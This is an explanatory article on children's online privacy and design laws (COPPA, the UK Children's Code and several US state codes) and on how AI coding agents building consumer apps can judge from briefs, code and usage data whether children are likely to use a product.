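# How child-specific design duties should shape AI agents that build consumer software

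## What are child design duties, and why do they matter to an AI agent that writes software?

Child design duties are legal obligations on the people and companies that run apps, games and websites to build those products with children in mind. They govern details such as which personal data a product collects, who can see a new user's profile, and whether location tracking is on by default. Most of these duties come from two kinds of law. The 1998 US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents control over the data that online services collect from children under 13. Design codes, which are more recent, are laws or statutory codes that set duties for the design and data use of online products that people under 18 are likely to use. The first was the UK's Children's Code, in force since September 2020.

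Coding agents build a growing amount of consumer software. These AI systems plan, write, test and often deploy a program from instructions in ordinary language. The client, the person or company giving those instructions, may never have heard of either kind of law.

### COPPA: consent from a parent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the COPPA Rule, the regulation that implements COPPA. The Rule took effect in April 2000, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The agency revised it in 2013 and 2025, and gave businesses until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the 2025 changes.

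The eCFR's current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* applies to the operator of a commercial online service if the service is directed to children under 13 or the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The operator must publish its data practices, notify parents directly and, with some exceptions, obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting a child's personal information. Consent is verifiable if the method gives reasonable assurance that the person agreeing is the parent. Acceptable methods include a signed form and a card payment that notifies the account holder. Parents can later inspect the data and refuse further use of it. The operator may not demand more data than a game or other activity reasonably needs, and it must keep the data it holds secure.

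The Rule defines personal information to include persistent identifiers, such as a number in a cookie, an IP address or a device's serial number, if they can recognise a user over time and across services. It also makes an operator responsible for data that another company collects directly from the operator's users, if the operator benefits from the arrangement. A developer can therefore trigger the consent duty by adding an advertising SDK (a software development kit, or ready-made third-party code) to a children's game, even if the game never asks for a name. The Rule makes an exception for identifiers used only to support a product's internal operations, such as finding faults or limiting how often an advertisement appears, but the exception does not cover behavioural advertising.

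### The UK Children's Code: protection in the design

COPPA centres on a parent's permission. The Children's Code puts most of the burden on the product itself, on the grounds that parents in practice can often only accept a service's data practices or keep their child off it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the code, which is formally titled *Age appropriate design* (2022).

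| | COPPA | UK Children's Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a child | Anyone under 13 | Anyone under 18 |
| What triggers the duties | A service directed to children, or actual knowledge that a user is a child | A service likely to be accessed by children |
| What it mainly requires | Notice and verifiable parental consent before data collection | Fifteen design standards, including high-privacy defaults and an impact assessment before launch |

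Parliament chose the words "likely to be accessed by" because child protection regimes abroad that covered only services designed for children had left a gap. The regulator reads "likely" as more probable than not, though that test has complications.

Suppose a hypothetical music app for the general public has many 15-year-old listeners. COPPA doesn't protect them because they are over 12, but the Children's Code applies to the app in full. A second hypothetical product, a drawing game for 7-year-olds, has parents' consent to share each player's location with other players. That consent meets COPPA's main requirement, but under the Children's Code, location sharing should still be off by default and switch back off at the end of every session, unless the company can show a compelling reason to do otherwise.

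The code has indirect legal force. Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the regulator to produce it, and companies have had to conform since 2 September 2021. A company that departs from the code does not automatically break the law. Breaches arise under the UK GDPR, which is the general data protection law, or under the separate rules on cookies and electronic marketing. Under section 127 of the 2018 Act, the regulator must take the code into account when judging whether a service has met those obligations, and so must courts where it is relevant. A company that ignored the code will find it harder to show that it used children's data fairly. Fines for serious breaches run to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

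The fifteen standards, in short form, are these:

1. **Best interests:** treat children's best interests as a primary consideration in design.
2. **Impact assessment:** assess and reduce the risks that data use poses to children.
3. **Age-appropriate application:** establish users' ages as firmly as the risks warrant, or apply the standards to everyone.
4. **Transparency:** explain data use briefly, in language that suits the child's age.
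5. **Detrimental use:** keep children's data out of uses known to harm their wellbeing.
6. **Policies:** keep to the terms, age limits and behaviour rules the service publishes.
7. **Default settings:** start settings at high privacy.
8. **Data minimisation:** collect and keep only what the features in use need.
9. **Data sharing:** do not disclose children's data.
10. **Geolocation:** start with location off, and show the child when tracking is active.
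11. **Parental controls:** tell the child about them, and show when a parent is monitoring.
12. **Profiling:** start with it off, and guard against harmful effects if it is on.
13. **Nudge techniques:** do not steer children into giving up data or privacy.
14. **Connected toys and devices:** include tools that make conformity possible.
15. **Online tools:** give children easy ways to use their data rights and report concerns.

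A service must meet every standard relevant to it. Standards 7, 9, 10 and 12 allow an exception if the company can show a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests.

The first standard comes from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, under which "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. Article 3 names welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. The code applies the same principle to companies that design online services. These companies can still make money. Children's interests are *a* primary consideration, which a company has to weigh against others, although the regulator thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The standard is hard for a programmer to use alone because it doesn't translate directly into code.

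The seventh standard, high-privacy defaults, is much easier to build. These settings start at their most protective value and change only if the user changes them. Other users cannot see a child's data until the child allows it. The company uses only the data the service cannot run without, and optional uses, including personalisation and anything that lets third parties use the data, stay off until the child turns them on. The regulator's reason is that many children never change their settings. Data that the core service needs requires no setting, but the code includes a warning against defining "core" too broadly. In its example of a music download service, searching for tracks, receiving recommendations and showing others what you are listening to are three separate elements with different data needs. When an update adds a feature, the feature's settings must also start at high privacy.

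Some of this has also been in the UK GDPR itself since 5 February 2026. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amended its provision on data protection by design. A company whose service is likely to be accessed by children must now consider "children's higher protection matters" when it chooses its technical and organisational measures. These matters are how best to protect and support children who use the service, and the fact that children may know less about the risks and their rights and have needs that change with age. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, an official guide for businesses, says the change embeds principles such as high privacy by default in the UK GDPR. Section 81 is looser than that, because it lists things to consider and prescribes no setting. *Data protection by design and by default*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's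 Office, which is the regulator, advises that a company that already conforms to the code is likely to satisfy the new duty. The change matters most to a company that never thought about children, because that omission can now breach the UK GDPR directly.

California, Maryland, Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina have since enacted design codes of their own, parts of which American courts have blocked.

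### From a brief to a live app

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) distinguish AI-assisted programming from "vibe coding". In AI-assisted programming, a developer uses a model to write pieces of code but still designs the product and reviews the result. In vibe coding, a person describes the product in ordinary language and a coding agent builds all of it. Two widely used tools for vibe coding are Claude Code, which developers run from a command line, and Lovable, a Swedish platform that also serves people who cannot program.

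Suppose a client types, "Make me a spelling game with player profiles and a weekly leaderboard." The brief mentions neither children nor privacy. Profiles and a leaderboard suggest accounts, so the agent adds a sign-up page, and someone has to decide what information to collect. An email address and a password are common choices. A full name, a date of birth and a photograph are easy to add, and each becomes personal data that the client holds in a database. If the agent writes no rule for deleting old accounts, the client keeps them indefinitely.

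The agent then designs the screens and sets the permissions behind them. The leaderboard can show real names or nicknames. A profile can be open to the whole internet, to other players or to nobody, and the agent has to pick one because the program will not run without a rule. It may then add third-party code, such as an analytics SDK to count visits, a sign-in button from a large platform, or an advertising SDK if the client has mentioned revenue. Any of these may send device identifiers to another company.

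The agent then tests what it has built. Ordinary tests check that features work, so they can pass whether a profile is public or private. The last step is deployment, which no longer needs a second technical person. Lovable has offered built-in hosting, databases, storage and sign-in since September 2025, according to the investment research site Sacra. The UK code requires a company to complete its impact assessment before launch and to let the findings influence the design. In this workflow, the company may have only a few minutes to do that between writing the brief and publishing the app.

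A permission that nobody reviewed can expose users' data. Deng and colleagues cite an official 2025 vulnerability entry for sites generated by Lovable. The sites' databases had inadequate rules on which rows each visitor could read, so strangers could retrieve users' data without logging in. The entry does not concern children in particular, but design codes also regulate who can see a user's data.

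### How many apps, and whose

Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, a figure that Deng and colleagues repeat. Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025) had already given the same rate in July 2025. The rate has since risen to 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, according to *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Verna (2026), who runs growth at Lovable. Verna also reports more than a billion monthly visits to apps built on the platform. All of these figures are the company's own.

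Most projects probably never reach the public. Deng and colleagues collected 8,695 web applications that agents had written almost entirely, and found 984 (11.3%) live on the internet. They drew on open-source projects with reasonable documentation, so the share among Lovable's projects could be quite different. If it were the same, roughly 19,000 new Lovable apps would go live every day. None of these figures shows how many of the apps children use.

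The Next Web reported in June 2026 that 80% of Lovable's users were non-technical, based on the company's unaudited data. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* reports that eight in ten survey respondents intended to earn money from what they had built. That intention matters legally because COPPA covers services operated for commercial purposes, and the Children's Code covers services of a kind normally provided for payment, including free games funded by advertising. A parent's weekend project can fall under both once it carries advertisements.

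### Who makes the choices now

The Children's Code assumes an organisation with staff. Under it, a company should consult its data protection officer if it has one, seek the views of children and parents where its size and the risks justify it, and consult the regulator before launch if a high risk remains. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, wrote in the foreword that coders, interface designers and system engineers should work with the standards day to day. Even professionals find this difficult. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, argue that bodies such as the UK regulator supply standards and principles but much less practical guidance for the people who build products.

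A company with lawyers could at least close that gap by asking them. A client who types one sentence into a coding agent may have no lawyer, no engineer and no idea that there was anything to ask. The agent then makes the choices about data fields, visibility and SDKs. Under the UK GDPR, responsibility generally stays with whoever decides why and how to use the personal data, which will usually be the client. The client may therefore be responsible for a public profile or an advertising SDK without having known that there was a choice.

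An agent needs to know whether a product will reach children and, if so, how that should affect what it builds. Treating every product as a children's product has little downside for some settings, and the UK code accepts it as an alternative to establishing users' ages, but it does not work as a general policy. A gambling site or a dating app needs to keep children out, and the code expressly warns against making such services child-friendly. Parental consent forms would make no sense in accounting software.

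## When does the law treat a product as reaching children?

Some products are clearly for adults, such as accounting software, or clearly for children, such as a spelling game. Most consumer apps fall somewhere in between, and each law draws the line in a different place. The test is mainly whether a product targets children under COPPA, and whether children are likely to use it under the UK Children's Code. California and Vermont use lists of indicators that cover both. Under all of these laws, an app can count as reaching children even if the client says it is for adults.

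Suppose a client asks for a habit tracker in which a cartoon pet grows whenever the user drinks water or goes to bed on time. The client intends it for office workers and plans to advertise to them.

### COPPA: whom the product targets

COPPA's main test is whether a commercial service, or part of one, is directed to children under 13. The wording in force appears in the eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The FTC considers:

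- the product's subject, its visual content and its language;
- animated characters, and activities or rewards of a kind that children like;
- music and other sound;
- the age of any models, and the presence of child stars or of celebrities with child fans;
- whether advertisements for the product, or inside it, address children;
- reliable empirical evidence of who the audience is;
- evidence of whom the company meant to reach.

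No factor has a fixed weight. The 2025 amendments added four examples of evidence about the actual or intended audience: marketing material and plans, statements to consumers or third parties, reviews, and the ages of people who use similar services. The Federal Trade Commission said these examples explain how it already applied the test and do not change the test's substance.

Most commenters on the draft accepted the first two examples, because a company controls its own marketing and statements. The FTC said that these are often compelling direct evidence. Reviews and similar services drew more criticism. Critics said that competitors could plant false reviews, that a company rarely knows the ages of another company's users, and that nobody could tell what counts as "similar". The FTC kept both examples but accepted that they may deserve little weight in some cases. It does not expect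 companies to monitor every review, but it noted that many already track reviews and their competitors' demographics, and what they learn can count against them.

The FTC also considered an exemption for companies that could show children under 13 made up no more than a set percentage of their users. One supporter argued that companies would then study their audiences without fear of creating evidence against themselves. Most commenters opposed the exemption because companies could manipulate the figures, audiences change over time, and counting children would mean collecting more data from everyone. The FTC dropped it, partly because small companies could not afford the analysis. COPPA therefore has no numerical threshold, and it covers a product aimed at children no matter how few children use it.

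A product is not child-directed just because its content is suitable for children. The habit tracker's cartoon pet and rewards count towards treating it as child-directed, but it is intended for adults and marketed to them, so it is probably outside this part of COPPA. The case for treating it as child-directed would be stronger if the client later advertised it as a way to get children to brush their teeth.

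### Mixed audiences and actual knowledge

Some products are directed to children even though children are not their primary audience. COPPA calls these mixed-audience products. To identify them, the FTC first uses the factors above to decide whether a product is directed to children. If it is, the FTC uses the same factors to decide whether children are the primary audience.

The category determines whom the company must protect. If children are the primary audience, the company must treat every visitor as a child. A company with a mixed-audience product may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA's protections only to those who say they are under 13. With limited exceptions, it must ask before it collects personal information. The question must be neutral, so the form cannot have an adult age filled in by default or encourage visitors to lie.

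COPPA does not require a company to verify the age a user enters. Some commenters wanted stronger checks, but the Federal Trade Commission said it lacked the evidence to weigh their costs and benefits. A company can therefore let a 10-year-old who claims to be 30 past a mixed-audience age screen without breaching COPPA, unless it learns the child's real age some other way. The same screen would not protect the company on a spelling game for 7-year-olds, because children are that game's primary audience.

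Gibson Dunn's law firm summary, *FTC Updates to COPPA Rule Impose New Compliance Obligations for Online Services* (2025), explains that COPPA covers general-audience products only when their operators have actual knowledge that a visitor is a child. These operators have no general duty to investigate visitors' ages.

A company can acquire this knowledge by accident. Wilson Elser's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to Rule Protecting Children’s Data*, a note by another law firm, cites the settlement with the review site Yelp as an example of the attention businesses must pay to known signs of child users. Yelp paid $450,000 in 2014 to settle FTC allegations that its app had accepted registrations from people whose birth dates showed they were under 13. Yelp was a general-audience service, but the birth dates in its records gave it the knowledge. A coding agent recreates the problem if it adds a date-of-birth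 field to a sign-up page but writes no code to act on the answer.

A company can also gain the same knowledge through advertising systems. Many companies send a flag with traffic that comes from a child, and the Federal Trade Commission treats a company that receives the flag as having actual knowledge. An age signal from an operating system can have a similar effect.

The operator of a child-directed app is strictly liable for the data that an advertising SDK collects in the app, even if it doesn't know about the collection. The SDK's provider is liable only if it actually knows that the app is directed to children.

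### The UK: more than a trivial number of children

A product aimed at adults or at everyone still comes under the Children's Code if a "significant number" of under-18s use it or are likely to, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in *‘Likely to be accessed’ by children*.

A "significant" number of children here means only more than a trivial number. It need not be large, either in absolute terms or as a share of users. The ICO declined to set a figure because services differ in size, in how many children they attract and in the risks their data use creates.

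It lists evidence that a company could consider instead. Much of it resembles COPPA's factors: cartoons, music, game-like features, popular influencers, marketing, and the appeal of similar services. The list also includes estimates of how many children use the product, complaints about child users, advertisements that children click on, and business records suggesting that children are part of the market. A company could also consider whether anything effective keeps children out, though asking users to state their own age is not enough.

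Hypothetical cases in the guidance give some idea of scale:

- A dating site for adults has about two million monthly users in the UK, and market research finds more than 50,000 users aged 15 to 17. That is about 2.5%, and the site concludes that the number is significant.
- A dating site for people over 50 has about 200,000 monthly users and finds fewer than 20 children a month, or about 0.01%. It removes them and concludes that the code does not apply.
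- An adults-only social media service uses software that flags 1% to 3% of its logged-in users as under 18. It concludes that it is covered, although every one of those users had claimed to be an adult.

The ICO warns that these figures are not benchmarks. They do show that a share of a few per cent can be enough.

Until September 2022, the ICO did not apply the code to services meant only for adults. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK data regulator targets porn sites*, eleven civil society groups brought a legal challenge in 2021, arguing that "likely to be accessed" covers any service that children actually use. The ICO then changed its position. It explained in its *LTBA guidance impact assessment* that growing research showed children were using services aimed at adults. It also said that companies were weakening the code by claiming that they had no significant number of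 child users.

An age limit in the terms of service therefore does not exempt a product from the code. The company can either apply the code's standards to all users in proportion to the risks, or keep children out by effective means, in which case the code does not apply. In one of the ICO's examples, 8,000 children reach a pornography site's age check but get no further, so the site stays outside the code.

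The ICO also says that the code does not cover every service a child could in theory open. In another of its examples, a small business that helps parents return to work finds no sign of child users, records that conclusion and does nothing more. The operator of a sewing site decides that pupils who study sewing may well visit, but makes no changes because the site's privacy settings are already high by default and its data use carries little risk.

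The sewing site is relevant to a coding agent because it shows that the classification can require little extra work when the defaults are already protective. The company must still be able to justify its conclusion, record it, and revisit it if the audience changes. The ICO takes these efforts into account when deciding whether to act against a company that has misjudged its audience.

The client behind the habit tracker would have to make this assessment. The tracker's cartoon character and reward system are both on the ICO's list, and children might use the app even though the client intends it for office workers.

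### California: any one of six indicators

California's design code applies to a business whose product people under 18 are likely to access. The statute defines this as a product that one could reasonably expect children to access, judged by six indicators. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers California, reproduces them in full. In short form, they are:

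1. **A:** The product is directed to children under COPPA.
2. **B:** Reliable evidence about the audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
3. **C:** It carries advertisements marketed to children.
4. **D:** It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a product that meets indicator B.
5. **E:** It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities with child fans.
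6. **F:** The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience.

The statute does not specify how many indicators a product must meet. In its 12 March 2026 decision on whether to block the law while the case continues, the court read the statute as requiring only one. It found nothing in the wording that requires a combination, and it also relied on the structure of the list. Indicator D refers to indicator B alone, which would make little sense if B could not bring a product within the law by itself. Indicators B and F use different evidence to prove the same fact, so if the law required both, a company whose own research showed many child users could escape the law by disputing outside figures.

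The ruling is preliminary, and California's courts have the final word on what a California statute means. The reading is still fairly safe to plan around, because NetChoice, the trade association challenging the law, reads the indicators the same way.

This makes the definition very broad. California argued that the law could cover ride-hailing, ticketing and payment services, which have no childlike features, if enough children use them. The court accepted this reasoning but noted that nobody had yet produced evidence of how many children do. Indicator E, by contrast, can cover a product because of how it looks, even before any child has used it. The habit tracker's cartoon pet could be enough, although under COPPA it is only one factor among many. A company could reply that the statute still requires a reasonable expectation of child users, but the court did not examine how far that phrase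 narrows indicator E.

The law also excludes many small companies because it covers only for-profit businesses that pass a threshold in California's general privacy law, based on revenue or on the amount of personal information they deal in. In 2025 the revenue threshold was about $26.6 million a year. Few apps that one person builds with a coding agent will reach that level, at least at first. Covered businesses face civil penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 per child for an intentional one.

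### Vermont: 2% of the audience

Vermont's design code takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gravel & Shea's *Vermont Attorney General’s Office Seeks Public Comments on Age-Appropriate Design Code Rules* (2026) reports that the code applies once 2% of a product's users are minors. Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* says only that the law "appears" to set that threshold.

The statute itself, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025), confirms the number. A product is "reasonably likely to be accessed" if it meets any of four conditions:

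- The product is directed to children under COPPA.
- Reliable evidence shows that people aged 2 to 17 make up at least 2% of the audience that routinely uses it.
- The company's own research shows the same share.
- The company knew, or should have known, that minors made up at least 2% of the audience.

Gravel & Shea's summary mentions what a business knows or has evidence of, but leaves out the words "should have known". Those words matter for a client that never checks who its audience is, because not checking is no defence if the answer was obvious. However, the client is not allowed to collect extra personal data to find out.

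Two per cent is a low threshold. Roughly a fifth of Americans are under 18, so a product whose users resembled the general population would have about ten times that share. An app with 500 users would reach the threshold with ten children. Whether the habit tracker qualified would depend mainly on how many teenagers installed it. Its cartoon pet would count only as one of the COPPA factors, whereas in California it would matter in itself.

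A company owes the duties only to "covered minors", meaning Vermont residents whom it actually knows to be under 18 or has labelled as minors using the age assurance methods in the state's rules. A company could therefore pass the 2% threshold without knowing of any particular minor it must protect.

A proposed Vermont rule would close most of that gap. Gravel & Shea report that it would require age assurance on any service that covered minors are reasonably likely to access, so a company could no longer avoid the duties by not asking users' ages. The rule's official entry, *Age Assurance Privacy* (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2026), lists it as proposed, with comments due by 2 October 2026.

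In Vermont, a covered business can be any size, but it must do business in the state, earn most of its annual revenue from online services, and decide why and how it uses personal data. A one-person game studio qualifies, but a bakery with a popular ordering app probably does not, because most of its revenue comes from selling baked goods. The definition is hard to apply to a free app that earns no revenue.

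Nebraska's design code, like Vermont's, protects only known minors. It covers a user whom the service "knows to be a minor", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AADC Comparison Chart Nebraska vs. Vermont* (2025). Nebraska originally limited the law to companies that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Loeb & Loeb report that an amendment effective 17 July 2026 removed that limit, which brings in many more small developers. South Carolina's code, in force since 5 February 2026, applies to services that minors are reasonably likely to access.

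### What regulators have used as evidence

Enforcement cases show how these tests apply to real products. The American cases described here ended in settlements, so their facts are government allegations that no court tested. The British cases rest on the ICO's own findings, and both TikTok and Reddit appealed.

A company's sales pitches can be the clearest evidence of its audience. In September 2019, Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and New York's attorney general. YouTube described itself as a general-audience site and told at least one advertising company that it had no users under 13. But it told the toy maker Mattel that it led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11, and it made similar claims to Hasbro. Many individual channels were directed to children, and the pitches helped to show that YouTube knew it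 was collecting data from their viewers for targeted advertising, so the government did not have to show that YouTube as a whole was directed to children.

The operator of Genshin Impact, a fantasy role-playing game, settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for $20 million in January 2025. The game is rated for players aged 13 and over in the US, but the FTC alleged that it was directed to younger children, citing its anime-style art and its promotion by influencers with young followings. The complaint also concerned the sale of randomised prizes. The company disputed many of the allegations. In its notes on the amended Rule, the FTC says that content ratings serve purposes that do not fully match COPPA's test. A teen rating is therefore weak protection for a client whose game looks made for children.

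The government's case against Disney concerned how the company labelled its YouTube videos. Companies that upload videos to YouTube must mark them as made for children or not, and the label controls whether YouTube collects data for targeted advertising. According to the FTC, Disney set the label for whole channels instead of reviewing each video, so videos featuring characters from films such as *Frozen* and *Toy Story* carried the "not made for kids" label of the channel they appeared on. YouTube had told Disney in 2020 that it had corrected the label on more than 300 videos. The government filed the case on 3 September 2025, with the text of the Rule attached as the FTC's *Appendix A* (2025), and Disney agreed to pay $10 million. An AI agent that builds a video or game catalogue may well make the same mistake by applying one audience setting to everything.

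Complaints from parents can prove that a company knew children were using its product. Musical.ly, the video app that later became part of TikTok, paid $5.7 million in February 2019 after the FTC alleged that it had received thousands of complaints from parents whose children under 13 had opened accounts. The ICO uses the same kind of evidence in a hypothetical case, in which parents repeatedly contact the publisher of an adults-only video game about their children's in-app purchases.

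Warnings from a company's own staff can have a similar effect. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, after estimating that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used the app in 2020, against its rules. The ICO found that employees had raised concerns with some senior colleagues and that the company had not responded adequately.

A company does not avoid child-specific duties by not collecting users' ages. Imgur, an image-sharing site, never asked its users how old they were. Its terms told parents to let children under 13 use the site only under supervision, but its owner, MediaLab, had no way to check whether they did. When the regulator asked how many children used the site, MediaLab said it did not know. It had removed no underage accounts in the previous twelve months.

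The ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) gives the regulator's own estimate of how many children used Imgur. The ICO combined official population figures with surveys by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which parents named the apps and sites where their children watched videos. It estimated that Imgur had between 46,000 and 96,000 users under 13 in the years 2021 to 2023, and between 24,000 and 101,000 aged 13 to 17. These ranges are wide, but even the lowest figures are far more than trivial. The ICO first noticed Imgur because a published ranking placed it eleventh among the sites and apps on which British children watched videos.

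The ICO fined MediaLab £247,590 in February 2026. Of this, £165,375 was for using the data of children under 13 without a lawful basis, and £82,215 was for failing to carry out an impact assessment. MediaLab accepted the main finding on lawful basis. It had already withdrawn Imgur from the UK.

The UK GDPR requires a parent's authorisation when a company relies on consent to use the data of a child under 13 and offers its service "directly to a child". The ICO treats a service as offered directly to a child if it is open to everyone without an age restriction, or if its age limit admits anyone under 18. A small app with an ordinary sign-up page and no age limit fits that description. The ICO also lists offering online services directly to children among the activities that require an impact assessment.

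Reddit received a far larger penalty of £14,472,500, according to the ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026). The company's terms barred children under 13, but it had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025. It also admitted users aged 13 to 17, and did not assess the risks to them before January 2025. The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026) gives the regulator's estimate that a large number of children under 13 were on the platform. It adds that the age declaration Reddit introduced in 2025 is easy to bypass.

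Reddit's ban on children under 13 even undermined one of its arguments. The company argued that it needed the children's data to perform its contract with them. The ICO answered that Reddit had made no offer to anyone under 13, so no such contract existed, according to *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Children’s privacy in focus*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, concludes from the Reddit and Imgur cases that a clause in the terms and conditions does not keep children out. Reddit appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's penalties.

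A service can fall under the code without being meant for children, but the ICO's guidance excludes services that children could reach only in theory. DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026) agrees on the first point but reads the two British decisions more broadly than the guidance, as requiring a company to protect children wherever its service is accessible to them. In both cases, the regulator had estimates of how many children used the service, and the company's use of data carried real risks for them. A tax calculator is as accessible to a 12-year-old as Imgur was, but that alone does not bring it under the code.

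### The tests compared

| Test | Age limit | Trigger | Evidence that counts | Are small businesses exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA: directed to children | Under 13 | The product, or part of it, targets children | Subject, look, sound, advertising, marketing, audience data, reviews, users of similar products | No, though some nonprofits are |
| COPPA: mixed audience | Under 13 | The product is directed to children, but they are not its main audience | The same factors, then the age each visitor gives on a neutral screen | No, though some nonprofits are |
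| COPPA: actual knowledge | Under 13 | The operator knows that a user is a child | Birth dates, parents' complaints, advertising flags | No, though some nonprofits are |
| UK Children's Code | Under 18 | The product is intended for children, or more than a trivial number are likely to use it | Usage estimates, surveys, complaints, design, marketing, similar services, strength of age checks | No, but the measures should be proportionate to the risk |
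| California | Under 18 | Any one of six indicators, on the Ninth Circuit's reading | COPPA's factors, audience data, internal research, advertisements, design elements, similar products | Yes, below the thresholds in the state's general privacy law |
| Vermont, from 1 January 2027 | Under 18 | The product is directed to children under COPPA, or minors are at least 2% of its audience | COPPA's factors, audience data, internal research, what the company should have known | No, if most of their revenue comes from online services |

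## How can an agent tell from a brief, a codebase or usage data that children will use a product?

An agent that builds a new product has no users to observe. It can judge much from the product itself for COPPA's main test, but for the UK Children's Code and Vermont's 2% rule it has to predict who will use the product.

The evidence comes first from the client's brief, then the code and assets, and finally data from the live product. An agent that takes over an existing app may have all of it at once.

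| Stage | Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Subject, such as spelling or dinosaurs | The product is for children | Parents or teachers may be the real users |
| Brief | Stated users, such as "for everyone" | The client has no plan to keep children out | The client may never have thought about children |
| Brief | Business model | A free app needs no payment card, so a child can join alone | Parents pay for subscriptions that children use |
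| Code and assets | Cartoon characters, bright art, game rewards | The product appeals to children | Many products for adults share the style |
| Code and assets | Reading level | Short words and sentences suit young readers | Plain language also suits busy adults and language learners |
| Code and assets | Store category and content rating | A children's category states the intended audience | A low content rating means mild content, whoever the users are |
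| Code and assets | Advertising SDKs | A setting that marks traffic as child-directed means someone expected children | The SDK's mere presence reveals almost nothing about age |
| Live product | Analytics | Use that peaks after school suggests pupils | Teachers keep the same hours, and families share devices |
| Live product | Reviews and support messages | A parent's message can identify an actual child user | Most users never write |
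| Live product | Similar products | Children who use a close rival may use this product too | Small differences in design or marketing can change the audience |

### The brief

A product can be about children without being for them. A vaccination reminder for parents of toddlers mentions a child on every screen, but only adults use it. Moti, Senol and colleagues (2023) had this problem when compiling a list of child-directed websites for *Targeted and Troublesome*. They checked by hand the 2,500 sites their software had ranked most likely to be child-directed. About 64% were child-directed, and another 23% were related to children but meant mainly for parents or teachers.

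Their labelling rules are simple, and an agent could borrow them. A site counted as child-directed if it offered content, activities or games that children could use, or if children were the end users but a parent had to register first. A site whose child-related products were for adults to use did not count. An agent applying the same rule to an app would ask whether a child or an adult will be using it.

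If a client describes a product as "for families", children will very likely use it. "For everyone" is weaker evidence, because clients also say it about apps they never imagined children using. A brief that doesn't mention age is barely evidence either way, since a client who wants payroll software, for example, has no reason to mention it.

### The code and assets

The agent may create some of the evidence itself. Suppose a client asks for a plain habit tracker and the agent adds a cartoon pet to make it friendlier. The pet is a design element that counts as evidence under California's law and appears on the ICO's list. The agent should therefore repeat its estimate once it has designed the screens.

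Art style is better evidence of who a product might attract than of who the client intends it for. Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications*, looked at 334 games with mature ratings that their software had placed in a lower rating class. They judged about 9% to be possible "disguises", meaning games for older players whose cartoonish pictures or harmless descriptions could draw in children. An agent that inferred the intended audience from the art would get these games wrong, but the art would still be useful for estimating who is likely to play them.

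Content ratings describe what an app contains, but they are easy to misread as data about its audience. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) explains that developers answer a questionnaire about content such as violence, gambling and nudity, and the app stores assign a rating from the answers. Apple's 4+ rating means an app should contain nothing objectionable, so a tax calculator can have the same rating as a nursery-rhyme app. Ratings also vary between stores. In Australia, *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R18+ on Android and 15+ on Apple's store, although the screenshots were identical.

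Advertising and tracking code doesn't reliably indicate that a product is for adults, even though the law restricts its use on children. Moti and colleagues found at least one tracker on around 90% of the child-directed websites they visited, and advertisements targeted at the visitor on about 27%. An agent can, however, check how the advertising or tracking SDK is configured. If an earlier developer switched on the setting for child-directed traffic, that developer probably expected children.

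### The live product

Reviews can reveal that children use a product made for everybody. In *Age Matters*, Nirmani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) quote a reviewer of a photo app who wrote, "Even my six year old son uses Photos so easily." They searched seven million reviews of 70 popular Android apps for age-related terms such as "kid", "teenager" and "retired". About 237,000 matched, just over 3%. The researchers labelled a sample of 4,163 matches by hand and found that only 1,429, about a third, discussed age. An agent that relied on a keyword search alone would therefore get mostly false positives.

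Language models can do much of the sorting. RoBERTa, a small model that the researchers trained on their labelled reviews, classified 92.4% correctly. GPT-4.1, which had only instructions and a few examples, classified 87.1% correctly. GPT-4.1 found 95% of the reviews about age, but a quarter of those it flagged were about something else. That error is tolerable for a first pass, because the agent can reread the flagged reviews. The agent would also need to look only for reviews that describe a person under 18 using the product, since the researchers' category included reviews about older people struggling with small text and general praise for games that suit "all ages".

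An absence of complaints is weak evidence that children aren't using an app, especially a small one. Suppose exactly 2% of an app's users are under 18, which is Vermont's threshold. A random sample of 100 users would include no minors about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), and that chance falls below 5% only with a sample of about 150. Reviewers are also not a random sample, and a 12-year-old who has lied about their age has a reason not to reveal it.

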